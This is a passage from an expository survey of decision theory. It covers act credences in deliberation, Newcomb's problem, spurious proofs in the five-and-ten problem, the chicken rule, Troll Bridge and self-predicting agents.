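f = 0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

The only solution is *p* = *f* = 0.5. Her four conditional credences therefore together determine an act credence, although none of them is itself an act credence.

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's record to show how likely each choice is given the forecast. To get the probabilities EDT needs, the player must then also have credences about the forecasts, and combined with the record, these imply credences about her own choice. But Rabinowicz points out that EDT needs only the probabilities of outcomes given acts. A player who knows what past one-boxers and two-boxers found in the opaque box could use that record directly, without any opinion about how likely she is to take one box.

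CDT may need act credences as well. With the figures above, the player's credence that the box is full depends on how likely she thinks she is to take one box. This doesn't affect CDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem, but it does in some other games.

### Whether betting rates measure act credences

The betting argument assumes that the price the woman would pay shows how confident she is that she will carry the umbrella. Rabinowicz objects that it only shows what she would pay for betting and carrying the umbrella together. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to pull out and accelerate, but isn't willing to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will pull out. Likewise, if the woman has any doubt that she will carry the umbrella, she shouldn't pay 10 for a bet that can return at most 10.

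Levi replies that this changes the example. In his version, the woman controls both the umbrella and the bet, so she can choose a combination of the two and be sure of getting it. If she has to consider the bet without controlling the umbrella, she is no longer deliberating about the umbrella, and Levi agrees that she can then have a credence about whether she will carry it. This is a fair reply about what she should choose, but the main difficulty remains, because a bet she can win at will doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to carry the umbrella before she was offered the bet.

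Suppose a diner likes red and white wine equally, and somebody offers her a bet on either choice, but not on both. She would lose nothing by paying the full stake for the bet on red and then ordering red, and the same goes for white. So her betting rate would be 1 for each, although the probabilities of two exclusive choices can't add up to more than 1. Levi answers that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both bets together, and that liking the wines equally doesn't determine what she should pay for either bet. But Rabinowicz offers the bets as alternatives, so she never has to buy both.

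Spohn used bets differently, to argue that an agent has no betting rate for her own acts. Leaving the umbrella is 7 units worse than carrying it. If a bet on leaving it costs 20 and returns 30, the woman gains 10 by winning, so she should take the bet and leave the umbrella. If the bet costs 4 and returns 6, she gains only 2, so she should refuse. The price is two thirds of the return in both cases. Whether she should take the bet therefore depends on how much she would gain, whereas a betting rate is supposed to depend only on the odds.

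In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek notes that Spohn's argument doesn't mention deliberation, so it would apply equally to acts the agent isn't yet deliberating about. Most defenders of the strong thesis don't want to deny that someone can have a credence about what she will do next week. Hájek would give up the link between credences and betting rates, since bets often interfere with what they are about. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because he would probably lie awake worrying.

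Rabinowicz agrees that deliberating agents have no proper betting rates for their options, but denies that they therefore lack act credences. He describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal them. The woman agrees to a price for a bet that returns 10 if she carries the umbrella, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. If her act credence is 0.7, buying at price *C* is worth 7 − *C* to her and selling is worth *C* − 7. Unless the price is 7, one of these is negative. If she judges the arrangement by whichever is worse, she will accept it only at a price of 7, which reveals her credence of 0.7. The arrangement gives her no extra reason to carry the umbrella, because she has no idea whether she will be buying or selling.

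Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare. The result also depends on the agent's cautious way of dealing with it, since she would refuse the arrangement under the rule that Levi favours for such cases. The example shows that act credences can have some connection with betting, but not that anyone could measure them in practice.

### Whether certainty removes an option

If betting rates aren't credences, the vacuity argument works only if there is another reason to think the agent is certain she will choose an admissible option. Hájek thinks a rational agent often shouldn't be certain of this. She has only her past behaviour and similar evidence to judge from, so she should allow some chance that she will choose badly. If she is 99 per cent confident of carrying the umbrella, leaving it is still a serious possibility, and EDT can again divide by the probability of leaving it.

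This makes the calculation possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible result. Suppose the woman would leave the umbrella only if a glimpse of clear sky distracted her. Her probability of rain given that she leaves it might then be 0.05, and the expected utility of leaving it would be 95. An EDT agent could prefer an act because she would perform it only in good weather.

An agent can be certain that she will choose rationally without knowing what she will choose, and Hájek suggests that deliberation is for finding this out. The woman, for example, can be sure that she will pick the better option before she has compared the two expected utilities to see which it is. Levi could reply that an ideal agent sees the answer immediately. But such an agent never deliberates, so the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation. This is close to Schwarz's suggestion that perfectly rational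 agents never calculate.

The third premise, which connects possibility with deliberation, seems the weakest. A diner may be certain that she will order the red wine and that she won't drink a glass of petrol, but she is able to do otherwise in both cases. In the ordinary sense, an option is available if the agent can take it. Levi uses a narrower sense, in which an option is available only if the agent isn't certain that she won't take it. Rabinowicz calls this controversial. He thinks it safer to say that something isn't an option if the agent believes she wouldn't do it even if she deliberated about it.

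On the ordinary meaning, the instruction to maximise isn't vacuous. The woman becomes certain that she will carry the umbrella because she has compared carrying it with leaving it, and the instruction ruled out leaving it when she made the comparison. On Levi's meaning, leaving it stops being an option once she is certain, but this only means that somebody who has made up her mind is no longer deliberating.

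### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn had a simpler argument for the strong thesis. An agent chooses the act she likes best, however likely she is to perform it, so act credences have no role in her decision and there is no reason to attribute them to her.

Rabinowicz replies that act credences might help an agent decide where to spend her effort. If an option looks unattractive and she thinks she is unlikely to choose it, she needn't examine it closely. Her act credences can also change as she deliberates and alter how attractive the acts look. In any case, Hájek argues that something can exist without being useful in a decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can prefer sunshine to rain even though the preference makes no difference to what she should do.

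Hájek also objects that the strong thesis would make credences disappear for no good reason. In the afternoon, a diner might have a credence of one half that she will order red wine that evening. This credence would have to disappear when she begins to deliberate, and a new one would appear after she decides, although she has learned nothing in the meantime that would normally justify the changes. Other credences would disappear too. If a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he couldn't have a credence that she will worry, because it would be the same as his credence that he will go to Iraq.

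In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think that gaps like these are common and harmless. (The title refers to Hájek's name for the strong thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. A constable who reported that afternoon that she was 75 per cent confident would mislead his superiors, because she is between opinions. Anyone who takes time to revise her beliefs will have such gaps, and they will affect related beliefs, such as whether the butler will strike again.

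One could equally say that Marple still has her old credence but has stopped relying on it. Liu and Price accept this, and think it matters little whether one calls the stored figure a credence. The comparison with Marple makes gaps in credence less alarming but doesn't establish the strong thesis, because she is weighing evidence, and Levi and Spohn think deciding what to do is different from that.

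### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce rejects the strong thesis because he thinks free action requires act credences. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) sets out his view in detail. Joyce distinguishes an act from the decision to perform it. On his view, the woman regards carrying the umbrella as up to her if she is sure that deciding to carry it would cause her to carry it and deciding not to would cause her to leave it.

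Her beliefs about her own decisions can, in the right conditions, make themselves true. If she becomes convinced that she has decided to carry the umbrella, then she has. On Joyce's account, her confidence that she will decide to carry it rises as carrying it looks better to her, and deliberation ordinarily ends when she is certain. This is reasonable because each increase in her confidence is itself evidence for what she believes. The same reasoning about the weather would be wishful thinking, since believing that it will stay dry doesn't keep it dry.

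Joyce's *evidential autonomy thesis* therefore holds that a deliberating agent may set aside her evidence about what she is likely to do. It covers only acts she is now deliberating about and thinks depend entirely on her decision. If the woman has carried her umbrella on 95 of the last 100 cloudy days, an observer should expect her to carry it today, but she may disregard that record. Joyce also denies that her act credence can be a reason to act. He considers it a fallacy to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should", and he excludes act credences from expected utility calculations.

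This gives a different answer to the vacuity argument. The woman's certainty that she will carry the umbrella depends on her decision and would change if she changed her mind. She can therefore be certain and still regard leaving it as open to her, whereas she couldn't regard yesterday's weather as open. But an EDT agent who reaches complete certainty in Joyce's way still faces the division by zero, and so needs conditional probabilities that don't come from the usual definition.

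### Resolutions that are hard to keep

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Vavova argues that examples like choosing between two wines hide the tension between deciding and predicting, because both making the choice and carrying it out are easy. She borrows Berislav Marušić's example of someone considering a marathon, which would require months of training, after keeping about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner believes she will keep this one, she seems to be ignoring her evidence. But if she believes she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it.

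Vavova compares this with a case in which the runner is sure to do the training but must win a lottery to enter the race, with a 30 per cent chance of winning. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both cases. The runner should view them differently, because she can decide to keep training but can't decide to win a lottery. If she treats her record like lottery odds, she makes a mistake about what is up to her, and that mistake could cause her to fail.

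Yet she shouldn't ignore her record either. A smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail has a reason to find support and to avoid starting in a stressful month. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out, and sketches two ways to make this precise, without developing either in detail. The runner could be more confident of success than her record suggests, because the outcome is up to her. Or she could accept the 30 per cent figure but regard it as a less reliable estimate than the odds in the lottery.

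The marathon case matters a great deal for promises and ambitions, but it doesn't bear directly on Levi's argument. Levi counts something as an option only if the agent is sure she will carry it out once she chooses it. A person can choose today to sign up for a marathon, but the training depends on many later choices, and Levi already allows her to have credences about those.

### Belief, intention and evidence

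Liu and Price argue that Levi and Joyce disagree less than they seem to, because they use "belief" and "prediction" differently. In Ramsey's 1926 theory, which belongs to the same tradition as Levi's, an agent's credences are whatever best explains her choices between gambles. Liu and Price compare the gambles to a row of switches she can turn on or off. The pattern of switches reveals her credences about the weather, horse races and so on. But it can't reveal a credence about how she will set one of the switches, because she simply sets it. On this view, deciding produces an intention, and the belief that she will perform the act comes only afterwards.

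Joyce counts the intention as partly a belief, so that an agent's growing inclination to carry the umbrella is a growing credence that she will carry it. Liu and Price argue that one can translate either account into the other, and that on both, an agent deciding what to do doesn't settle the matter by looking at evidence about herself. They trace this to what philosophers call transparency. A woman asked whether she believes that it is raining looks out of the window and doesn't examine her own mind. Similarly, when asked what she is going to do, she normally answers by considering what would be best.

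Liu and Price illustrate the point with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a prediction. If her second question were whether he expects to order toast today, it would seem only to repeat the first. A phone in his pocket could predict his order from his past breakfasts while he was still deciding. Whether he then has an act credence depends on whether one counts the phone as part of the agent, which they regard as another choice about words.

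This explains much of the dispute between Levi and Joyce, but some real disagreement remains. Hájek thinks that a deliberating agent has better evidence about her choice than an onlooker does, because she knows everything the onlooker knows and can also notice her own inclinations. Liu and Price hold that she does not weigh such evidence at all while deliberating, which goes further than Joyce's claim that she may ignore it. What one calls her state of mind also doesn't settle whether the conditional probabilities that EDT requires exist when she is certain what she will do.

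### Separating prediction from decision

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, avoids some of these questions by dividing an agent into a part that predicts and a part that decides. The predicting part has credences about everything, including what the deciding part will do. It prefers the act with the highest expected reward given that act, which is the quantity that EDT tells an agent to maximise. To avoid dividing by zero, Hoang assumes that the predicting part gives every option some positive probability. Even if it has inspected the deciding part closely, the deciding part might change slightly before it makes its choice. (A program that can prove what it will do doesn't have this margin of doubt.)

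Hoang applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows everything the player knows, and perhaps more. The predictor works out a probability that she will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Let *p* be the player's own act credence for taking one box, and let σ² be the variance of the predictor's probability as she sees it, which measures how far she expects it to differ from hers. Hoang proves that taking one box has at least as high an expected reward, by EDT's standard, exactly when

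σ² ÷ (p × (1 − p)) ≥ small prize ÷ large prize

The left-hand side is the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing, so this is an instance of the condition Sjölander derived. Suppose *p* is 0.5, and the player thinks the predictor's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Then σ² is 0.16 and the left-hand side is 0.64, far above the 0.001 needed. If she thinks the predictor knows no more about her than she does, σ² is zero and EDT recommends taking both boxes. As in the tickle defence, an agent who knows herself well enough learns nothing about the box from her choice.

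Hoang's other theorem concerns whether an agent can count on herself to choose well. A prize is in one of *n* boxes, and the agent may open one. Somebody who knows her act credences has put the prize in the first box that she gives a credence of 1/*n* or less to opening. There must be such a box, because otherwise her credences would add up to more than 1. She knows how the prize was hidden, so she knows where it is.

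If there are three boxes and the agent's act credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the prize is in the second box, because it is the first with a credence no greater than one third. The agent is therefore 70 per cent confident that she will open a different box. If she then becomes 90 per cent confident that she will open the second box, with 5 per cent for each of the others, the prize is in the first. Whatever her act credences, the prize is in a box that she has at most a 1/*n* credence of opening. With ten boxes, she must be at least 90 per cent confident that she will open the wrong one.

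In this game, an EDT agent who has act credences can't be certain of choosing an admissible option, however rational she is, so the second premise of the vacuity argument can't be true of her. The theorem limits only what she can expect of herself, and she may still open the right box. Hoang concludes that maximising expected reward is a property that an agent's decisions can have, but that no decision procedure can guarantee it in every problem.

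The result holds only when the reward depends on the agent's credences about her own acts. It doesn't apply to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, because AIXI's environment can't respond to such credences. It also doesn't apply to the woman with the umbrella, because being almost certain that she will carry it doesn't make rain any less likely.

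## Programs that prove what they will do

Levi, Joyce and Hájek disagree partly about what counts as a belief or an option, which makes their arguments hard to test. Programs that reason by formal proof are easier to check, because each step of a proof is either valid or invalid. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the five-and-ten problem, in which a deterministic program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. The program can read its own source code and that of its surroundings, which pay out whichever bill it takes. Yet such a program can take the $5 without making a logical mistake.

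### How a valid proof leads to the worse choice

The program spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form, where *x* and *y* can each be $0, $5 or $10:

If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*.

If it finds a proof of such a sentence in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The proofs use "if" as logicians do. "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. When a woman stays at home all day, the sentence "if she goes out today, she finds a million dollars" is true in this sense, although going out would not have made her rich.

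Now consider this sentence:

S: If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

S looks false, but a proof of it would lead the program to make it true:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true too, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

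These steps alone don't show that S has a proof, but they do when combined with Löb's theorem, from 1955. The theorem covers formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs and proofs. According to the theorem, if such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S", it can prove S. The four steps above rely only on the source code, so the system can carry them out. S therefore has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

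The theorem works because arithmetic can express sentences that refer to their own provability. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of S. By the four steps, S is then true. This argument proves "if L has a proof, then S", which is L itself. So L has a proof, and therefore S does too.

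The system never proves anything false. S is true because the program takes the $5, and "if I take the $10, I get $10" is true for the same reason. The program goes wrong by using a logical "if" to judge what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S a *spurious proof*. Further thought wouldn't help the program, because its reasoning contains no error to find. It can know its own choice without contradiction and still choose badly.

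People can also have odd beliefs about options they reject. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief is harmless because she still takes the better bill. The program's odd belief is about the better bill, and it stops the program from taking it.

The example favours the $5, since the program takes the $10 only by default. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that such a program only looks for one kind of sentence and isn't really trying to maximise. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly. A fairer program would look for any proof about the payoff of each bill and take the bill with the higher proved payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that this program can fail too, but only if it can prove that it would find the spurious proof before any proof of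 a different payoff for the same bill. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT.)

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traces the problem to maximising itself. A program that only has to get at least $7 can look for an act that provably pays that much and perform it. It performs the act its proof is about, so the "if" part of the statement it proves is true. A maximiser also has to prove something about the acts it rejects. A less ambitious program can have the same problem if it compares acts. Suppose it takes the $10 by default and switches only if it can prove that taking the $5 pays more. A spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $1 would make it switch to the $5.

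### Doing whatever one has proved one won't do

One repair is to make sure that the program can never prove which bill it will reject. Vladimir Slepnev describes a rule for this in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), and credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself:

- If there is a proof that the program won't perform some act, it performs that act immediately.
- Otherwise, it finds a proof of the payoff of each act and performs the act with the highest.

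The first part is called *playing chicken with the universe*. Suppose the system proved that the program won't take the $10. The program would then take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, there is no such proof. Nor can it prove "if I take the $10, I get $0", because together with the obvious "if I take the $10, I get $10" that would imply that the program doesn't take the $10. The program therefore finds only the sensible payoffs and takes the $10. The same rule makes it take one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the program's own code.

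The program can't prove from its own axioms what it will do, but people can still work it out, for example by using stronger axioms. This is close to what Levi wanted, since the program doesn't rule out any option before comparing them.

The rule has drawbacks. Slepnev's version relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given sentence has a proof. Benson-Tilsen adds that the program seems to undermine its knowledge of itself, and that it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code.

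Benson-Tilsen also shows that the rule is hard to avoid. He considers simple programs with an oracle that look for proofs of each act's possible payoffs in a fixed order. Suppose the first payoff a program checks is $0 for taking the $10 bill and $5 for taking the $5 bill. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it would record a payoff of $0 for that bill and take the $5. The program can prove this from its checking order, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that it won't take the $10.

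Suppose the program starts its search with the highest conceivable payoff for each bill. If it proved that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that the $10 pays this enormous sum, so it would take the $10 after all. This is another way of playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best act in every problem of this kind.

### Shorter proofs, random acts and forgetting

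A program could instead try short proofs first. This works in the basic five-and-ten problem, because there is a short proof that each bill pays its face value. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a case where the surroundings run a long calculation before they pay the $10. The spurious proof may then be shorter than the sensible one, because it can skip the calculation, which never runs since the program takes the $5. Limiting the length of proofs has a similar weakness, since the right limit depends on the problem and the program has no general way to find it.

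Another repair is to make the program unsure of its own choice. But doubt about its hardware doesn't guarantee a sensible comparison, just as a small chance of leaving the umbrella at home didn't. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a program would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore rates going right as terrible because of the damage, and keeps going left for that bad reason.

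It is better for the program to try each act at random occasionally and learn from the results, which researchers call *epsilon-exploration*. If it faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and picks a bill at random in 2 per cent of rounds, it takes the $5 by chance in 1 per cent of rounds. This costs it an average of 5 cents a round, but it learns what each bill pays. The program must not be able to predict which rounds are random, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

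Even then, a random act can have different results from the same act done deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft, so the applicant could learn that stealing is profitable. But if she stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in her code and not hire her.

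Leong, in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), suggests forgetting. A program that knows it maximises can consistently suppose only that it takes the $10, so it has nothing to decide. Leong would have it set this knowledge aside and remember only that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Its average payoff is then

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

This is highest when *p* is 0, so it takes the $10. Every value of *p* describes a program that could exist, so the comparison involves nothing impossible. It also needs no random exploration. Leong regards playing chicken as a trick that lets a program act as though it had forgotten.

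The difficulty is deciding what the program should forget. In a simplified version of one of Leong's examples, one door leads to a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and another leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. A program that has forgotten that it maximises can't predict what it would choose behind the second door, so it can't tell which door is better. It can avoid this by choosing a complete plan for both stages at once. But Leong's method is informal, and he leaves open how to identify, in general, the right information to erase.

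### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, poses a harder test of these repairs. A program can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. But if the program crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the program crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, meaning that the system can prove a contradiction.

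The program performs the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if it can't prove that crossing is better. Let T be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The proof is similar to the one for the $5 bill:

1. Suppose T has a proof, and suppose that the program crosses.
2. It crosses only if it has also proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. The system can verify that the program crosses by running its code. It can therefore prove two different payoffs for the same act, which is a contradiction.
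4. So the system is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the program gets −10.
5. So if T has a proof, T is true, and by Löb's theorem T has a proof.

The program therefore stays. That choice is defensible, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't prove that crossing is safe. Its reasoning is less defensible, because it should treat the outcome of crossing as uncertain but instead proves that the bridge would blow up.

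An agent that maximises expected utility can refuse to cross even when the risk seems worth taking. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its logic is unsound, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. Demski considers such an agent that also plays chicken, which means that it performs any act to which it assigns a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Then it would never cross to gain utility, so if it crosses, it must be playing chicken, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove, without the supposition, that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because the proof makes it certain of the explosion.

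Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. According to Demski, an agent that learns gradually about logic could cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, and then discover the proof and stop crossing.

Preferring short proofs also fails. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an earlier version of the case, in which the program crosses only if it finds a proof shorter than a fixed limit that crossing yields 10. The proof that crossing yields nothing is short. Any proof that it yields 10 must be longer than the limit, because otherwise the program would find it and cross, so trusting the shorter proof gives the wrong answer.

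Forgetting does not help much here either. It suits problems where the payoff depends only on what the program does. The troll also responds to why the program crosses, so the program would have to forget information it needs.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* argues that the program's reasoning is sane because crossing would show that its logic is broken, so it should not cross. Demski replies that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is mad. Otherwise she might avoid a move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it. This answer is persuasive about chess, but Demski admits that Troll Bridge may be too hard and that perhaps no agent can avoid this kind of reasoning.

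Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion. An EDT agent treats smoking as evidence of a lesion, and the program treats crossing as evidence of a fault in its logic. *A Counterexample* similarly diagnoses the proof as working backwards from the act to the search that caused it. A causal theorist would remove that link, but nobody has a good way of doing this for logical reasoning.

### Impossible outputs in FDT

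FDT needs a solution to this problem because an FDT agent must consider outputs that her procedure could not produce. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

Neither of the obvious methods works. If the agent uses a logical "if", she may find a spurious proof. If she uses ordinary conditional probability, she has to divide by zero, like an EDT agent who is certain what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider having her imagine using a different procedure. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled her actual procedure, so she would still need to work out what the predictor would have forecast if that procedure had a different output.

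They solve this by giving the agent a diagram of what depends on what, including logical and mathematical facts. In the five-and-ten problem, she sets the output to "take the $10", follows the arrow to the payout and finds $10. A diagram with no arrow from the output to the soundness of the agent's logic would also deal with Troll Bridge. She would keep her 99 per cent confidence in that logic when she imagines crossing, so crossing would have an expected utility of 9.8.

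These solutions depend mainly on the diagrams, and FDT includes no method for drawing them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning such a diagram from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may turn out to be impossible. People also manage to think about how their choices affect what others predict, which is a good reason to think that workable methods exist. But a method for drawing the diagram has to do what a supposition rule does, which is to determine which facts stay fixed when the output changes.

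### Agents that learn about themselves

Several papers from 2025 study agents that predict themselves using probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when agents would keep their own way of deciding over time. Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their acts will succeed, and the paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. In Troll Bridge, however, an agent whose probabilities respect proofs can still find the troublesome proof, so using probabilities doesn't remove every problem of this kind.

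In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) modify AIXI, which normally treats its own acts as coming from outside the world it predicts. Their version predicts its acts and observations together, and uses its acts as evidence about the world, much as an EDT agent does. They prove that it can fail to learn even a world in which each observation copies the act before it. In the proof, however, an adversary picks the acts, and it is an open question whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure. The agent does learn deterministic worlds if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

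Wyeth and Hutter favour another approach, which uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle lets an agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain the agent. A program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but the theory still assumes unlimited computing power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes the strategy of a self-predicting agent. Earlier work only assumed that such a set was possible, and it also required the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any set of strategies and environments.

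In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that self-predicting agents can learn to predict one another correctly if their hypotheses include the true universe. Each agent's strategy then becomes the best one according to its own beliefs. But an agent can correctly predict what happens and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues describe how such an error can trap ordinary learning agents, which don't predict their own acts. If such an agent believes that any change of strategy would be catastrophic, it never changes its strategy, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the belief.

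## Choosing after the prediction has been made

By the time the player in Newcomb's problem chooses, the opaque box is already full or empty. If the predictor is perfect, it is hard to say what she should suppose the box contains when she considers the act she won't perform.

### Four claims that conflict

Suppose that the predictor never makes a mistake. Each of these claims then seems true:

1. The forecast would be right whichever act the player performed.
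2. The opaque box is already full or already empty before she chooses.
3. She can take one box, and she can take both.
4. Whatever is in the box would still be there whichever act she performed.

These claims can't all be true. Suppose the opaque box is full, which means the predictor expected her to take only that box. By claim 3, she can take both. If she did, by claim 4 the box would still be full, so the prediction would have been wrong. But by claim 1, it would have been right. If the box is empty, supposing that she takes only that box leads to the same contradiction.

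Claim 3 matters because, on the usual account, every statement about what would happen if something impossible happened is true. If the player could not take both boxes, then "if she took both, the forecast would be right" and "if she took both, the forecast would be wrong" would both be trivially true.

She can consistently believe that she will take one box, that the predictor foresaw this, and that the box is full. The contradiction arises only when she asks what would happen if she took both. The main responses differ over which claim to give up.

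| Response | Claim it gives up | What it puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | The forecast would be right whichever act she performed | The forecast is right, but would have been wrong if she had acted otherwise |
| EDT and FDT | The contents would be the same whichever act she performed | Each act goes with the contents that fit it |
| There is no real choice | She can perform either act | Only the act that the predictor foresaw is possible |

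Claim 2 is part of the description of the problem, so giving it up would change the subject.

### Holding the past fixed

A *causal counterfactual* is a statement of what would happen if an act were different while the past stayed the same. In a *backtracking counterfactual*, the past differs to fit the act. An example is the earlier remark that the sound sleeper would have gone to bed at ten if she had got up at six.

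CDT relies on the causal kind, and the best-known account of it comes from David Lewis. *Causal Decision Theory is false* explains it with the example of Richard Nixon, who didn't press the button on a washing machine. To find out what would have happened if he had, we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which he presses it. Their history matches ours exactly until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" slightly breaches our laws of nature. Perhaps a neuron fires in Nixon's brain that in fact did not. After that, everything follows our laws again. He presses the button, the machine runs and his clothes are ready an hour later. Like Pearl's method, this breaks the link between the act and its causes but leaves the causes unchanged.

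Suppose a player takes one box and finds the million. In the nearest world where she takes both, a few of her neurons fire differently, but the predictor made the same forecast yesterday and the million is still there, so she leaves with $1,001,000. The forecast is false in that world, but the predictor may still never make a mistake in ours. Similarly, a prediction written in a diary on Monday about what someone will eat on Tuesday may be correct, even though it would have been wrong if she had eaten something else. A causal theorist can therefore accept that the predictor is always right and deny only that it would have been right whatever the player did.

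In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong objects to this way of imagining other choices. He calls the results *decision counterfactuals* and regards them as inconsistent. If a prisoner in fact betrays his partner, a causal theorist imagines someone who is the betraying kind until the moment of choice and then "magically" cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the theorist imagines a player who is a two-boxer when the predictor studies him and becomes a one-boxer when he chooses.

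Leong prefers *raw counterfactuals*, which are complete and consistent alternatives in which a different act comes with a different history. He thinks decision counterfactuals are useful as approximations to these. Working out what past would have led someone to take an umbrella she left at home would be a lot of work, and it usually makes no difference to whether she would get wet. The approximation fails when the part of the past that would have to change also affects the payoff, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem.

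A causal theorist can reply that we can suppose an act without supposing what caused it. Someone who asks what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button wants to know what the button would have done, and doesn't need to know why he would have pressed it. Including the causes could give the wrong answer. For example, a doctor who wants to know what a drug would do to a healthy patient should not imagine that the patient has the disease that would normally lead her to prescribe it.

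This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, because a world with a small miracle breaks our laws of nature without contradicting itself. But the reply doesn't show that the player should compare acts in this way when somebody has already paid her based on what causes those acts.

### Letting the forecast vary

EDT and FDT agents match each act with a forecast that fits it. Neither theory requires the choice to affect the past. The player compares two histories. In one, her way of thinking leads the predictor to expect one box and later leads her to take one. In the other, a different way of thinking leads the predictor to expect two boxes and later leads her to take both. In both, causes come before their effects and the box never changes from empty to full. Leong suggests saying that the player "shifts counterfactuals" rather than that she changes her decision, because she will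 only ever make one decision.

An EDT agent can agree with Lewis about what would have happened if she had taken the other option. She only denies that this should guide her choice.

Some people describe the link between the choice and the forecast as a kind of control. *Can you control the past?* argues that a person can "control" events she has no causal contact with, including past ones. Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that receive the same inputs, so whatever one does, the other does too, even if it is light years away. The essay concludes that you could move somebody else's arm in another room by moving your own, and calls this extremely weird. A causal theorist can accept that the twins always match and still refuse to call it control, because neither twin sends the other anything, but the choice of word doesn't determine whether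 an agent should take the link into account.

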